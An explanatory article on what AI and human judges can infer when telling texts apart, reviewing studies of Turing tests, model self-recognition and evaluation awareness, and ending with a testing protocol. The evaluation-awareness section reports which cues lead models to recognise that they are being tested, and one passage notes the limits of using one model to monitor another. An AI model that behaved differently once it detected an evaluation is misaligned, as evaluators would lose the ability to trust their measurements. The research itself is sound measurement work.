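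Repetition doesn't help a judge with the wrong idea of each author's style. If it is right on 40% of single replies, a majority vote over 25 replies will be right only 15% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If all 25 replies contain the same misleading opening phrase, they may provide little more evidence than one reply.

### Valid and invalid inferences

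In the three-word example, a judge can identify the models better than by guessing, even though all three words are good answers and neither model is more capable.

If two models differ in capability on a set of questions, their answers must differ too. Suppose model A answers 90% of the questions correctly and model B answers 60%. Replacing each answer with "right" or "wrong" is a kind of rewriting, and the TV between the marks is 0.3. Since rewriting can't increase TV, the TV between the original answers must be at least 0.3. But models can give different answers and still be equally capable.

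If the total variation distance (TV) between the models' answers were zero, the models would be equally capable on those questions. But failing to tell them apart cannot establish that TV is zero.

| Result | What follows | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| A judge scores well above chance | The texts differ in a way the judge can use | One author is more capable, or the judge knows its own style |
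| A judge scores at chance | This judge, with this prompt, made no measurable use of any difference | The texts are alike, or their authors are equally capable |
| A judge scores far below chance | The judge can tell the texts apart but assigns the wrong labels | The judge can't discriminate |
| A trained classifier succeeds where a model fails | The texts contain a signal that the model didn't use | The model couldn't learn to use it |
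| A judge's score falls to chance after normalization | The judge probably relied on something the normalization removed | No signal remains |
| One model gives more correct answers to new questions | It is more capable on questions of that kind | Which model it is, or how it would do on other tasks |

These inferences assume that the prompt doesn't reveal the answer and that the sample is large enough. A judge that gets 50 of 100 items right could have a true accuracy between about 40% and 60%.

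On benchmarks with an LLM judge, a win rate far from 50% shows that the judge responds to some difference between two models' answers. A win rate of 50% may come from two differences that cancel out, for example if one model is more often correct and the other has better formatting. A larger benchmark doesn't solve this, because even aslight preference for one model's layout can decide the result. If that preference leads the judge to choose the model in 51% of comparisons, the model has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead over 10,000 independent comparisons.

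A developer who uses one model to monitor another faces the same limits, because a monitor that fails to recognise its own outputs in a test might still recognise them under other conditions.

### Turing tests with human and model judges

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. A pass can mean that the machine writes just as people do, or that the judge missed the differences.

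*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by measuring the texts and the judges independently. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that a judge couldn't succeed by spotting mistakes, and paired each AI answer with a human one. A classifier using 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, identified the human answer with 98.3% accuracy in pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% in pairs with GPT-5. By the AUC limit, 92.5% accuracy would require a TV of at least about 0.6.

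More than 3,800 people then judged one pair each, and the GPT models judged the same pairs many times. Half the judges had to find the AI answer and half the human one. The table gives their sensitivity (d′), which is 0 for guessing and negative when a judge tends to choose the wrong answer.

| Judge | AI answers by | "Which is the AI's?" | "Which is the human's?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
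| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Together, the results from the two questions show that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whichever question it was asked. The first result alone would have suggested that GPT-4 could recognise AI text, and the second alone that it had the labels reversed.

People did much worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4, although the classifier's accuracy fell by only six points. They still relied partly on length, which no longer separated the two kinds of answer, and made little use of typos and punctuation, which did. Much of their difficulty therefore came from failing to use the cues that were available. GPT-5 used those cues well, and its scores were close to the maximum, since d′ could not exceed about 2.6 with only four judgments for each pair and order.

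Asking a judge how it decided is a poor substitute for measuring which features predict its choices. GPT-5 named many of the features that predicted its choices but was often wrong about their direction. For example, it listed detail and readability as signs of AI text, but it was more likely to judge detailed, readable text to be human.

Conversations give similar results. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 games from an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which a human interrogator spoke to a person and an AI for five minutes and then decided which was which. Language models read both transcripts and also decided which was the AI. In some games, the AI had instructions to play an introverted college student.

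| Judge | All games | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

The overall human score averages a good score and one clearly below chance, which makes it look as if the interrogators could barely tell the witnesses apart. When the AI had a persona, they took it for the human about 60% of the time. If they had been unable to distinguish the two kinds of witness, that figure would have been about 50%. A pass rate far enough above 50% is therefore evidence that the judges noticed a difference and misread it.

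GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, scored 89.4% overall and still performed well against personas. But it scored only 59.0% on Eliza, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether a system passes. These scores also do not show that current models could recognise one another equally well, because the AI witnesses were older than the best judges, and those judges may have seen the witnesses' text in training.

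Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, show how much information a model can leave unused when it gives a verdict. Using the same 557 games, they first asked models directly which dialogue involved two humans. They then had each model rate single dialogues on 32 statements, such as whether the replies were brief and casual, and fitted a classifier to the ratings.

| Model | Direct verdict on a pair | Classifier using its ratings of single dialogues |
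|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.7% | 70.6% |

The GPT-OSS models noticed many of the relevant traits but often drew the wrong conclusion from them. The classifier had the advantage of labelled games, so its higher scores don't measure what the models could do unaided.

Human judges made the same kind of mistake in a Finnish experiment. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 people questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own role prompt and matched the length of the human answers. Seventeen of the final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds but were right in only two. They had noticed a real difference but assumed that an AI couldn't write colloquially.

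ChatGPT passed by the researchers' criterion because the judges' score didn't differ significantly from chance. With only 36 games, that is weak evidence that the judges performed at chance. The identification ratio, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, the judges would be right about two thirds of the time.

### Self-recognition as evidence of a self

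Some researchers treat a model's recognition of its own text as a counterpart of the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its reflection. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) proposes showing a model one passage it wrote and one by another model, then asking which fits its own style. According to the paper, success would fit functional definitions of self-reference but wouldn't confirm conscious self-awareness.

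A good score is not enough to support even the functional claim. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 separated its own answers from human ones very well, but so did a classifier that used 12 text features and had no self to recognize. The task only requires a model to notice a difference between the texts and label it correctly. If other models identify GPT-5's text just as reliably, GPT-5's success is not evidence that it has special access to itself.

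Failure is equally hard to interpret. Post-training may have made a model avoid identifying any text as its own, and the model may then fail the test regardless of what it represents internally.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looks inside the network instead. It distinguishes a model's ability to recognise its own material from an internal mark that labels the material as its own, and reports the mark in 13 of 25 open models. Editing the few directions that carry the mark removed recognition in seven models and modes. The edit also changed the role a model took in a game where it was never asked who had written a message.

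This is stronger evidence than a recognition score because the edit had an effect outside the authorship question. It shows that the mark has a function in the network, but the mark, like the direction found in Llama, might represent text by chat assistants in general.

### Recognising an evaluation

A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so developers want to know how well models tell evaluations from ordinary use (deployment). Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It is hard to measure because the two kinds of conversation usually differ in much more than their purpose.

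In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to separate benchmark questions from real users' prompts of similar length. One classifier labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluations. But when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user prompts in a benchmark format such as multiple choice, the classifier also labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations. Rewriting prompts in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the classifier was relying on the rigid format.

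Devbunova then trained a classifier on both kinds of prompt in both formats, and the false alarm rate fell to 7.2%. She concludes that the classifier had learned the underlying context. It may instead have learned to recognise the datasets, since the informal "evaluation" prompts were all opening lines from one dialogue collection and the reformatted user prompts were all in DeepSeek's wording. A test on evaluation prompts from a new source, reformatted by a different model, would help distinguish these explanations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise argues for rewritten controls, because apparent awareness may be sensitivity to surface cues.

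The style of the model that took part in a conversation can also affect the result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 judge models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The judges answered questions such as whether the conversation came from a test suite or from production. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so they separated the two collections fairly well.

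To find out what else influenced the judges, the researchers had six models each judge deployment transcripts from all six. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how often judges answered "evaluation", even though every transcript came from real use. All six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least suspicious. The effect persisted when a judge regenerated as many as the last nine messages itself, which suggests that the original model's influence on the earlier messages was enough to affect the judgment.

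Users may bring different tasks to different models, so Li and colleagues ran another experiment with only the first user message and one reply. The judge saw either the original model's reply or one the judge had written to the same message. The table gives the average share of "evaluation" answers.

| Model in the original conversation | With its own reply | With the judge's reply |
|---|---|---|
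| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

With the judge's replies, the rows differ only in the user's task, and suspicion varies across them by about 0.10. With the original replies, it varies by about 0.15, and Opus moves from most suspicious to least. The effect of the replies must have been larger than 0.15, because it also offset an opposing difference between tasks. Compared with the judges' replies, Opus's own replies raised suspicion by 0.08 and GPT-5.4's raised it by 0.31. That difference of 0.23 is more than twice the largest difference between tasks.

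The researchers attribute this to response style, but replies also differ in what they say and do, so substance may have contributed. In this shortened form, the original model explained only 2.8% of the variation, and 1.0% when the judge wrote the reply. The effect is small for a single transcript but systematic, and it can change the ranking of judges. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family, and provide a statistical correction for when those aren't available.

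The wording of the question also mattered. On two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never classified conversations as meant to measure performance, but it usually classified the same conversations as coming from a test suite. One business task included a note that the final message would be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as proof of an evaluation, whereas GPT-5.4's reasoning was that real work is also reviewed. A single score for evaluation awareness therefore combines the cues a judge detects with its definition of an evaluation.

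### A protocol for testing discrimination

The following checks can all be part of the same experiment, and most cost little compared with generating the texts.

1. Calculate what simple rules would score on the same items. For code these might be "choose the longer solution" and "choose the one with a docstring". For prose, headings, lists and typical openings are obvious candidates. Barkhordar and Thapa found that such rules could beat GPT-5 at picking out its own code from Grok's. It is best to choose the rules before seeing the results.

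2. Report balanced accuracy along with the share of "yes" answers to the judge's own texts and to other texts. The two yes-rates show whether a judge that scores 50% gave a mix of answers or the same answer every time. Refusals need a separate count, and confidence ratings are also worth collecting.

3. Randomise the order of the texts and, independently, the order of any names in the prompt. Otherwise a judge can succeed by matching the two orders, as in the early named-target runs. Showing each pair in both orders also measures position bias. A cheap extra check is to run the prompt with both texts blanked out. Any score that differs clearly from 50% must then come from the prompt.

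4. Ask about both targets for every pair, in separate prompts. The two answers together show whether a judge that scores below chance has swapped the names or just prefers one kind of text, as GPT-4 preferred longer answers.

5. Repeat the test on style-normalized copies to find out how far the judge relied on surface style. The copies need the same functional tests as the originals, because rewriting can introduce faults. One version of Barkhordar and Thapa's normalizer broke imports inside functions, and they had to repeat the affected judgments after fixing it. For prose, the same outside model should rewrite every text, and a person should check that the claims haven't changed. The simple rules also need recalculating, since a difference in length may survive.

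6. Train a classifier on labelled texts and test it on the same choices. Its score indicates how much signal the judge could have used, so a judge at 50% means something different when the classifier scores 95% than when it scores 55%. All texts on the same problem should be either in the training data or in the test data, so that the classifier can't benefit from having seen the problem before. The result is a working ceiling rather than a true one. In Hager and colleagues' dialogues, a word-counting classifier scored 47.0%, a fine-tuned encoder 78.5% and GPTZero 89.4%. Researchers who had tried only word counts might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

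7. Measure capability separately, with new tasks that a program or an answer key can mark. None of the other checks can turn an identity score into evidence about which model is better. The number of tasks should suit the size of the gap, since models of similar skill may need hundreds of questions to separate. The marking should accept any correct answer in any style, and no judge should see the answers before the scores are final.
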